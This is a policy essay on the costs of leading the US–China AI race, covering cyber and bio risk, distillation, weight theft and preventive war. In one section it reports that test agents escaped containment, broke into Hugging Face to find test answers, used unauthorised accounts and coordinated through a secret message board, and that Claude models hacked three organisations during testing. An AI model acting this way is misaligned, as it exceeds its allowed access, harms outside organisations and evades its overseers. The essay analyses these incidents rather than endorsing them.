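Developers have to make decisions about newer models without waiting for another trial. They compare each model's abilities with thresholds in their own safety policies and add safeguards if it reaches one. A developer may restrict a model because it can't rule out that the model would give dangerous help, whereas Hong and colleagues looked for help that they could measure. A company can therefore tighten its safeguards on biology without contradicting the trial, and doing so doesn't prove that the model would make an attack more likely.

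### Agents that act outside their instructions

An AI agent is a model that does tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks and switched off filters that it uses in its public products.

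The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. They also used four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets.

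Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and there is no sign that they were trying to harm it. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A demanding goal, a capable model and weak containment were enough to cause the breach, so this kind of breach doesn't require a criminal or a hostile state.

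OpenAI could have acted before its agents hacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company acknowledged in its 26 August technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the breach and described how the agents had worked together through a secret message board. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their review can't confirm OpenAI's account of the weeks before.

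OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests, where it found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the search covered more than 141,000 test runs, which works out to about one incident per 47,000 runs. That rate probably understates the problem, because many of the runs may have given the model no opportunity to reach a real system. It is also worrying that Anthropic discovered these incidents only when it searched for them.

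### How much of the risk is new?

AISI warns that its tests on simulated networks don't show whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. The networks have no staff watching for intruders, a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm, and the designers made sure that a route to full control exists. FAS describes a broader "mirage" view, whose supporters think that AI is overhyped and that the hype distracts policymakers from more ordinary problems.

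Another objection is that a frontier model creates risk only to the extent that it adds to the harm attackers can already do. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes this view of the Hugging Face breach, judging that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were familiar. It recommends long-established precautions, such as giving each account only the access it needs and replacing credentials often. The Five Eyes agencies also call their practical advice "not new".

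The breach is a good answer to the complaint about test conditions because Hugging Face is a real company with its own security team, and nobody had prepared a route into its systems. The agents found one without access to the source code. OpenAI concluded that the abilities seen in AISI's tests apply in the real world. However, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's agents had a lot of compute and none of the usual filters. The breach shows that frontier models can break into a working company's systems, but it is weaker evidence that a criminal using the public version of a model could do the same, or that either the agents or the criminal could take down a power grid.

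The argument about added harm is only partly right, because familiar techniques become more dangerous when they are cheap. AISI calculates that one attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. Neither model finished the attack, but a model that cost $85 per attempt and succeeded three times in ten would complete it for about $280 on average. The same work takes an expert 20 hours. An organisation that has neglected basic precautions may have been safe because it wasn't worth an expert's time. It would be much less safe if attacks cost a few hundred dollars and needed no expert.

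Sceptics of these risks have a better case in biology. Hong and colleagues compared novices with and without AI, which is the right way to measure how much AI helps, and found no significant difference. That puts the burden of proof on those who think newer models are dangerous, but the possible harm is so large that waiting for firm proof would be unwise.

### Is the leader worse off?

A security risk is a cost of leading only so far as it would be smaller at parity with China or behind it.

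Suppose a new model makes it easy to find a certain kind of software flaw. American companies use it to find and repair the flaws in their own systems, and China's hackers get an equally good model when China's developers have one. The table shows what happens to a company that needs two months for its repairs and to one that needs a year.

| Position of the United States | Repairs take 2 months | Repairs take 12 months |
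|---|---|---|
| Leads by 6 months | safe, with 4 months to spare | exposed for 6 months |
| Parity | exposed for 2 months | exposed for 12 months |
| Trails by 6 months | exposed for 8 months | exposed for 18 months |

Both companies are best off when their country leads. The example assumes that attackers can't use the leader's model during the first six months. If they got past its safeguards or stole a copy on the first day, each company would be exposed for the same length of time as at parity. The slow company is vulnerable in every case, which is why the Five Eyes agencies stress faster updates so heavily.

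The head start is worth little if defenders can't use the model. When Hugging Face investigated the breach by the most advanced American models, it turned to frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the analysis of malicious software. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company then used GLM-5.2, a weaker Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for trusted security teams. Axios also reports that in June the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by shutting off both models for everyone.

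Companies and governments made these choices, and they could choose differently. The Firefox repairs show how much defenders can gain from early access. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI has also used frontier models to look for security mistakes in its own cloud systems.

The head start is also short. A hundred days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones, Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3. Kimi K3's average on that network was closer to Opus 4.6's than to Mythos Preview's, which put its abilities about five months behind the frontier. AISI points out that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and the developer can't take back the copies. Releasing one therefore exposes every country to attack, including the developer's own.

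If the United States trailed China, it might be less exposed than the table suggests. If Chinese developers kept publishing their best models, American defenders could download them on the day of release. But the developers might stop publishing once they were ahead, and Chinese hackers could then have the models before anyone else. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, feared that kind of surprise from powerful enemies and called the belief in a large American lead "too complacent". The lead has held since then, but their warning still applies to models that Chinese developers may be keeping private. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might well have very good models that it hasn't released.

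A leading country could increase the danger to itself by advancing faster. It determines when an ability first exists, and if followers learn from it, faster progress gives attackers everywhere that ability sooner. The United States would gain time to fix security flaws if both it and China slowed down, but not if China caught up.

A lead in AI helps defenders less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. A software company can release a fix within days, but a new vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured, and a half-year lead would cover only part of that work. Zelikow and colleagues noted that the United States remained poorly prepared for biological threats despite the COVID-19 pandemic. But a country that trailed in AI would be little safer, because a contagious disease would spread across borders. A leader that keeps its models closed can at least limit the dangerous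 biological information people get from them until someone else publishes an equally good model.

Agents acting outside their instructions are the clearest case of a risk that falls hardest on the leader. Its companies are the first to run the most capable agents, often in internal tests with some safeguards off, and they have no earlier incidents to learn from. An agent with internet access can also damage computers in other countries, but a follower six months behind has time to learn from the leader's mistakes. Chinese developers can now read OpenAI's 37-page report on the Hugging Face breach, and the 91 pages by METR and Redwood, before they test agents as capable as the ones that escaped.

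## How quickly does a lead pass to rivals?

American frontier models have stayed only about half a year ahead of Chinese ones, although American companies have far more compute and keep their best models closed. One likely reason is that part of what a leader learns soon reaches its rivals. They can find out that something is possible, read published methods, hire the leader's staff, distil its models, steal their weights or download what it gives away. Distillation is the best documented of these routes, and American companies and security agencies described it in detail during 2026. There is much less public evidence about weight theft, though a single theft could pass on more than any other route.

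### Ideas and people

The knowledge that an approach works is the cheapest thing for rivals to copy. Suppose ten ideas for improving a model look equally promising, each costs $50 million to test, and only one works. A leader who tests them in random order will need 5.5 tries on average, at a cost of $275 million. A rival who can tell from the leader's product which idea worked pays $50 million. OpenAI's o1 may be an example, since DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months later, though DeepSeek may have started before o1 came out. A company can't keep this kind of knowledge secret while selling the product that reveals it.

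Published papers also pass on the method, which saves a follower much of the trial and error. The leading country's companies can stop publishing, but they learn from each other's papers too. Suppose four American labs each discover a different useful technique. If they publish, every lab in the world can use all four. If they don't, each American lab is one technique ahead of the Chinese labs but lacks the three that the other American labs found. The labs also lose the chance for outside researchers to find their mistakes.

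Researchers who move to a rival take knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. A company can limit what each employee sees, but colleagues who can't discuss their work solve problems more slowly. A government can restrict which foreigners its AI companies may hire. Qian's figures suggest that most Chinese-origin AI researchers who work in the United States stay, so a ban on hiring them would do the country more harm than good. It would stop a small outflow but drive away many of the people who help keep the country ahead.

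### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends questions to one model (the teacher) and trains another (the student) on the answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, explains how a developer can also do this to a competitor's model without permission. Suppose a follower wants its model to get better at repairing software:

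1. It buys access to the teacher, usually through resellers who hide where the requests come from.
2. It asks the teacher to invent thousands of varied repair tasks.
3. It has the teacher solve them and write out its reasoning step by step. Many US developers hide this "chain of thought", so the follower may have to trick the model into revealing it.
4. It uses the teacher to remove duplicates and mistakes from the collection.
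5. It trains the student to imitate the solutions that remain.
6. It gives the student new tasks, has the teacher grade the attempts, and reinforces whatever led to good grades.

In step 5, the student goes through the teacher's answer one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token before seeing it. Training reduces a penalty, the sum of −log *p* over the whole answer, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher used. A token adds 2.3 to the penalty if the student gave it a probability of 0.1, but only 0.7 if the student gave it 0.5. After billions of these corrections, the student tends to answer as the teacher would.

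A company can distil its own model more efficiently than an outsider can, because it also sees the probabilities the teacher model assigned to all the tokens it didn't output, while an outsider usually sees only the finished text. But the grading in step 6 makes up for some of that disadvantage. Checking whether a program still works after being rewritten in another language takes a very capable model, and a follower that can use someone else's doesn't have to build one first.

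A follower that uses distillation doesn't have to pay experts to write training examples or, as CNAS points out, use its own compute to generate them. Security that protects model weights doesn't prevent distillation, because the follower doesn't need access to the weights.

### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, which it does not sell in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in total. CNAS cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The table divides his estimate among the companies, assuming their exchanges were equally long.

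| Company | Exchanges | Tokens implied (billions) | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 | reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers on censored topics |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 32 to 85 | reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 122 to 325 | coding and tool use |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounts for about 1 percent of the exchanges. CNAS compares the total with the examples DeepSeek used for the imitation stage of its R1 model, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". A third is actually 8 to 21 times as large as the R1 set, and DeepSeek's share is smaller than that set. From these figures, MiniMax's operation appears large and Moonshot's sizeable, but the figures give little reason to think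 that DeepSeek depended on Claude.

Anthropic said it had identified each company with "high confidence" from internet addresses, request metadata and signs in the infrastructure. In some cases, industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms also helped. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

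Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's evidence, but OpenAI and Google reported similar attacks that month, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Google described one that used 100,000 queries. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported soon afterwards that none of the three Chinese companies had replied publicly.

### The September advisory and China's reply

The US government adopted the accusation in a memo of 23 April, in which Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, accused mostly Chinese actors of using disguised accounts to copy American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic made a new allegation, this time against people linked to Alibaba's Qwen division, according to a Reuters report cited by the fact-checking site Lenz.

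On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that the agencies believe this narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models and saved the Chinese companies research and compute costs.

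The agencies went further than Anthropic by saying which Chinese companies had distilled which American models. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they said Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, while Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They also said DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 was misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data.

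Some of these pairings can explain only part of a model's ability. The agencies linked DeepSeek's campaign to V3 and R1, and they listed GPT-5 among the American models it targeted. But V3 and R1 had both appeared by January 2025, and GPT-5 came out that August, so DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 only for later versions. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Fable 5's answers could have shaped only the last weeks of K3's training.

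The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes their position as being that Beijing tacitly encouraged the campaigns but did not direct them. SecureWorld points out that the agencies inferred even the government's awareness and gave no direct evidence of it.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry also accused the United States of double standards. In a longer version of the statement in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, it said American companies have disclosed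 in their own research reports that they extensively distilled Chinese models. It also called the geographic restrictions in some American companies' user agreements unfair.

The ministry called the charge baseless, but it spent most of its reply defending distillation and did not address the fraudulent accounts. Its point about double standards is only partly fair. Chinese companies publish their weights for others to use, so an American company can distil their models without hiding its identity. The ministry's claim that distillation is normal is stronger. American AI companies are also poorly placed to defend intellectual property, since artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission, as CyberScoop notes.

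### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

Anthropic says these Chinese labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It has an interest in saying so, because it wants tighter limits on China's access to chips, and the labs' progress would otherwise suggest that the present limits don't work.

The direct way to measure how much distillation helps would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Nobody outside the Chinese companies can do this, according to CNAS, which considers distillation a serious threat. Outsiders don't have the starting model, the company's own data or the distilled data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI has tested some public distilled models and found that they improved on particular benchmarks, but that doesn't show how much distillation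 adds to a frontier model.

CNAS also considers whether Chinese models' strengths could settle the question. Chinese models are closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles, perhaps because science and coding are easier to distil. But the scores would look the same if Chinese companies had put more of their own effort into the skills that customers pay for.

The dispute over Kimi K3 ran into the same problem. In July Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. An analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, an article in the Russian news site The Insider. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports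 that other researchers saw no evidence for the distillation claims, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. K3's use of the name Claude is some evidence that Claude's answers were in its training data. But those answers could have come from the internet, which contains a lot of text written by Claude, and a model trained on distilled data can also have real innovations.

CNAS argues that these distillation campaigns must work, because otherwise it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for competitive companies to run them. This is reasonable, but it only requires the benefit to exceed a low cost. If tokens cost $15 per million, even 400 billion would cost only $6 million. A company that spends hundreds of millions on training would gladly pay that for a modest improvement, so we can't infer much about the size of the benefit from its willingness to distil.

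MiniMax, a Chinese company, could start distilling a new American model (training its own model on the American one's answers) within a day of release, but Chinese models still trail American ones by about half a year. Most of that delay must therefore come from something other than collecting the American model's answers, such as preparing the data, training the new model or a shortage of chips. Without distillation, the delay might be longer.

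### Can the leader stop it?

American companies can make distillation slower and more expensive, but they probably can't stop it. The 24,000 accounts Anthropic found averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily match. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. CNAS found that CloseAI, a Chinese reseller, lists a "ban cost" among its normal operating expenses.

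A distiller can hide its name and location but not its questions, because the model has to process them. Thousands of similar questions about one narrow skill are a warning sign, but a careful distiller will spread them across several companies so that none sees the whole pattern. To detect it, the companies would have to pool what they know. According to CNAS, competition law and a federal law on stored communications make them cautious about sharing, and Amazon promises its cloud customers that it won't show their questions and answers to the model's developer. Breaking that promise would upset the businesses that pay the most for privacy.

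The agencies also advised companies to secretly give suspected distillers worse answers, which could also affect honest customers who are wrongly flagged. Suppose, using hypothetical but plausible numbers, that 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and that a detector catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 95 distillers and 999 honest customers. SecureWorld notes that now the advice is public, honest heavy users may wonder whether they are getting worse answers too.

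Hiding the chain of thought is cheaper, but it stops customers and outside researchers from seeing how a model reached its answer. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers often posed as them. A leading country would normally want these groups to have its best tools.

### Theft of model weights

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights immediately gets everything the model can do, including skills that distillation would miss. This cuts the follower lag for that model to almost nothing and saves the thief the whole cost of training. The thief still needs chips to run the model and doesn't automatically learn how to build the next one.

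In 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined five levels of security by the attackers each should be able to stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 organised criminals and disloyal employees. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by leading intelligence agencies, and level 5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A lead that a government considers vital would presumably attract operations of this last kind.

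To stop them, a developer would have to keep very few copies of the weights, store those copies on machines isolated from the internet, and make sure that no single employee could copy the weights. It would also have to check the chips and other equipment it buys, because a state can tamper with them before delivery.

One useful safeguard against theft of a model is a limit on how fast data can leave the building. The Insider gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, a copy takes up 2.8 terabytes. An ordinary fast connection of one gigabit per second could send that out in about six hours. A limit of one megabyte per second would raise the time to 32 days, which would give someone a good chance of noticing. The limit would still allow about 250,000 tokens of text per second.

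These precautions would slow the leader's own research, because researchers constantly copy, alter and test models, and each extra lock or approval takes time. Companies also sell access to their models through other firms' clouds, which puts copies in data centres they don't control. A country that made its weights safe from the best foreign spies might therefore give up part of the lead it was protecting.

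CNAS says American companies have invested heavily in cybersecurity and in programmes to detect disloyal employees. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI missed several signs that its own agents were breaking out of their test environments, which gives reason to doubt that these measures are enough to stop a state from stealing model weights. A company that overlooks such signs might also overlook a patient intruder. The comparison is loose, because securing a test environment is different from securing weights. Still, a developer would struggle to prove that its weights were safe, since spies would try to leave no trace.

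### Open release

Publishing a model's weights gives rivals as much as stealing them would, and it is legal. The leading American companies mostly avoid publishing theirs, so they lose little this way. But their advances can still reach everyone if one Chinese company distils an American model and publishes the result, because other Chinese companies can then learn from it without using fake accounts. To protect its lead, the United States would therefore have to stop nearly all the distillers, since any one that succeeds can share the result with the rest.

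The abilities may also spread without the safeguards. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep Claude's protections against misuse, and Kimi K3's weak safeguards fit that prediction. Just Security, a website on national security law, focuses more on the danger that the Chinese military will gain these abilities.

The United States could forbid only its own companies to publish, and doing so would make anyone who wanted an open model even more likely to choose a Chinese one. American developers also benefit from open release. If the commerce ministry is right about Chinese companies' research reports, American labs get back improved versions of some of the work that leaks from them.

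### When is it cheaper to follow?

Suppose being the only country with a new ability is worth $1 billion a month to the leader. If the follower catches up after eight months, the exclusive return on the leader's research is $8 billion. If distillation cuts the lead to four months, the return falls to $4 billion, although the research costs the same. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because the follower benefits from work it hasn't paid for.

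Let the leader's research bill be *R* and the follower's smaller bill be *r*. Once the follower has caught up, both countries benefit equally from the ability, so that part cancels out. Leading pays better than following only if:

*vL* > *R* − *r*

If the leader spends $5 billion on research and the follower spends $1 billion, the two strategies break even at a lag of four months. At eight months the leader is $4 billion better off than the follower, and at two months it is $2 billion worse off. In this formula, distillation hurts the leader by both shortening *L* and lowering *r*. At parity, where both countries invent and copy about equally, leaks in each direction would roughly balance.

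The lag hurts companies more than countries. A government may value six months of better cyber defence far more than any company can earn from selling it, so its *v* is larger and it may want to support research that is no longer profitable for companies. So far, governments haven't needed to do this on a large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic still earn far more than their Chinese rivals, which suggests that a half-year lead is long enough to reward the leader.

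### Can a copier take the lead?

A model trained only to imitate another can't gain abilities the other lacks, so distillation should keep a follower close behind the leader but not put it ahead. CNAS fears that distillation will make China "an even faster follower". It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, urging Chinese AI companies to free themselves from their "reliance on shortcuts".

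A follower's model could still become better at some skills than any of the models it learned from. The follower can distil several models, and CyberScoop reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American ones. It can also train its model on tasks with checkable answers, which can produce solutions that none of the original models found. But this training takes a great deal of compute, which is what Chinese companies are shortest of.

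Compute probably limits China more than knowledge does. The best American labs have many times as much compute as Chinese labs, whereas knowledge seems to reach China within days or months. The evidence can't fully separate the two limits, because a company with few chips also runs fewer experiments and so learns less on its own. Even Anthropic and CNAS, which advocate action against distillation, argue that a follower needs a lot of compute to turn distilled answers into a strong model.

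A follower also can't distil a model it can't access, such as those that American companies use internally before release. If those models begin to speed up AI research substantially, their developers will have more reason to keep them private for longer, and distillers will have to learn from older ones. But the developers would then go without the sales that pay for their research.

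## Does a lead invite attack or sabotage?

A rival that can't copy a leader's advances fast enough may try to slow the leader down. It could hack the leader's data centres, cut their power or, in the extreme case, bomb them. An open preventive attack, meant to stop the leader from becoming stronger later, looks very unlikely while the American lead is about half a year, though covert sabotage is easier to imagine. The danger depends heavily on what Chinese decision-makers believe about AI, and it would probably grow if the lead became longer.

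### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

War is so destructive that two rivals should almost always be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. One reason they sometimes fail, according to James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to use power it will hold later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) credit Robert Powell (2006) with the standard example of how a shift in power can cause a war even when neither side is hiding anything.

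Suppose a leader and a follower share something worth 1 in each period. Both value each period at 0.9 times the one before, so the whole stake is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The winner of a war would own all of it permanently. The follower has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now and would lose 1 by fighting, whether or not it wins. The expected value of war now to the follower is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

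The leader is about to acquire much more powerful AI, which will cut the follower's chance of winning a war to 0.1. A war would then be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to the follower, so the leader could take everything without resistance. To keep the peace now, the leader can offer the follower at most the whole stake in the present period, which is worth 1. Attacking now is worth 4 to the follower, so it attacks.

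A better deal would give the follower 0.4 in every period. That would also be worth 4 to the follower and would leave the leader 6, while war would give the leader only 5 on average, minus its own costs. But once the leader is stronger, nothing will make it keep giving the follower that share, and the follower knows this.

The result changes if the follower doubts that the shift will come. With a 10 percent chance of a shift, waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0) = 4.24, slightly more than war. The break-even chance is one in six. The result also depends on the cost of war. If fighting costs the follower 6, war now is worth −1, and the follower would do better to give up the whole stake.

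| What the follower expects | Cost of war | Value of war now | Value of waiting, at most | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain, permanent shift | 1 | 4 | 1 | attack |
| A 10 percent chance of a permanent shift | 1 | 4 | 4.24 | wait |
| A certain, permanent shift | 6 | −1 | 1 | wait |
| A certain shift that lasts one period | 1 | 4 | 4.24 | wait |
| A certain shift that lasts two periods | 1 | 4 | 3.92 | attack |

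In the last two rows, the leader takes the whole stake while it is stronger but doesn't use force to make its gains permanent, and the follower then recovers its old strength. These rows are closest to the present situation, since China has usually matched American models within months. They also suggest that a longer lead could provoke an attack that a short one would not, which is a reason to worry about the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

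The numbers are invented, but they show what the argument depends on. A nuclear-armed follower risks nuclear retaliation if it attacks, which makes war more harmful to it. If its own nuclear weapons would still protect it after the shift, as Fearon believes, it also has less reason to attack.

### How likely is an attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) develop a framework of variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and apply it to three scenarios involving AGI. They think the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a country is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers preventive military action more broadly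 and reaches the same conclusions.

The second finding is surprising, because most warnings are about a desperate follower. The example above suggests one reason. Suppose the leader already has AGI and a 0.9 chance of winning a war, which will fall to 0.5 when the follower catches up. If war costs the leader 1, fighting now is worth 8 and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The leader faces the same commitment problem as the follower, but with better weapons, so it may be tempted to start a war.

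Past cases are somewhat reassuring. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. States do sometimes attack another country's technology, as the United States did when it bombed Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Whether a lead in AI provokes an attack may depend more on what political leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, reports the RAND study's finding that an attack is most likely if political leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive advantage. The newsletter asks whether it is therefore wise to tell policymakers how powerful AI might become. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) likewise suggest that a preventive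 war may be less likely if policymakers don't believe AI will become that powerful.

Keeping the other side in doubt is hardly a workable policy for the United States. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues note. The Chinese government also has its own experts. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power, although a private company had achieved it. The US government has since tied AI companies more closely to the state by offering military contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

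Uncertainty might make preventive pressures especially strong, but it might also discourage political leaders from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*. The 10 percent case in the table shows uncertainty reducing preventive pressure. The pressure could instead grow if a government feared that the shift would come without warning, because it could no longer count on having time to react.

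In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, and that faster development could make relations more stable. Faster development would shorten the time in which rivals could misjudge each other, but it would also make the shift in power more sudden, which makes a preventive attack tempting. Her argument works best if AGI gives no one a decisive advantage, because clearing up the uncertainty would then calm both sides.

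States can also end up at war because they misjudge their strength. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. A country might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had broken into its military networks, so both sides could think they were likely to win. This risk would also exist if the countries were evenly matched, and might be greater then, since a clear lead leaves less doubt about who is stronger.

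It is hard to know whether any state has already sabotaged a rival's AI project. Patell and Guest treat preventive action over AI as a future risk and cite no example, but a successful covert operation might never become public, and training runs also fail for ordinary reasons. They suggest that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, may already have something like a kill switch for the power supply of important military data centres. Such access would be useful in any war, so it isn't evidence of a plan to stop American AI.

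### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In their view, a rival's attempt to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at most cognitive tasks) threatens a state because the rival could either lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They therefore expect states to threaten to sabotage any such project, starting with covert operations that degrade a training run and going as far as physical strikes on data centres.

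Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff in which no state dares to bid for dominance because others would wreck the attempt. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think the AI powers are already in it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, therefore presents MAIM as a forecast of what countries will do, with power plants as well as data centres among the targets.

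If the forecast is right, a country may lead in AI for as long as its rivals can tolerate the lead, but it will never win the greatest prize. This would remove the main reason to accept high costs to stay ahead.

Detection is a problem for the theory, because a state can deter a project only if it can tell when the project has become dangerous. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that intelligence about rivals' AI is too unreliable for this and that there is no clear threshold at which a state should act. In *The Manhattan Trap*, by contrast, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think a superintelligence project would be almost impossible to hide, because rivals could watch its energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers.

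Both views are partly right, because a huge data centre is much easier to detect than what its owner has trained there, particularly before the model is released. A Chinese intelligence agency could probably locate most of the relevant buildings without knowing whether the models inside were one year or ten years from superintelligence. It might then attack too late, or attack a project that posed no threat.

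Even what counts as a dangerous advantage is unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its rivals in most ways but can't escape nuclear retaliation, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it can also escape retaliation. An AI cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure would bring only subnuclear dominance. A rival that waited for signs of a strategic monopoly before acting might already have lost its power grid, but acting sooner might start a war over a threat it could have survived.

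Sabotage also has to work. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it relatively easy, and the escapes of OpenAI's agents in 2026 suggest that AI companies' security has serious gaps. But a lab can restart a ruined training run from a backup, and its researchers remember what they have learned. China would have to disable about 94 percent of the top American labs' compute to cancel their sixteenfold advantage through sabotage alone. Delaying one important project would be far easier, but China would have to do it repeatedly.

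In the worked example, the follower prefers war unless the chance of the shift is below one in six. Sabotage would therefore have to prevent the shift at least five times in six to make war unnecessary, even if the operation cost nothing and the leader never discovered it.

The methods most likely to work are also the most likely to start a war. A cyberattack that corrupts a training run kills nobody, and the victim may never find out who did it, but a missile strike on a data centre in Virginia would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that a threat to launch such a strike isn't credible, since the state making it would risk the destruction it wanted to avoid. Keeping the threat secret doesn't solve the problem, because a rival can't be deterred by a threat it doesn't know about.

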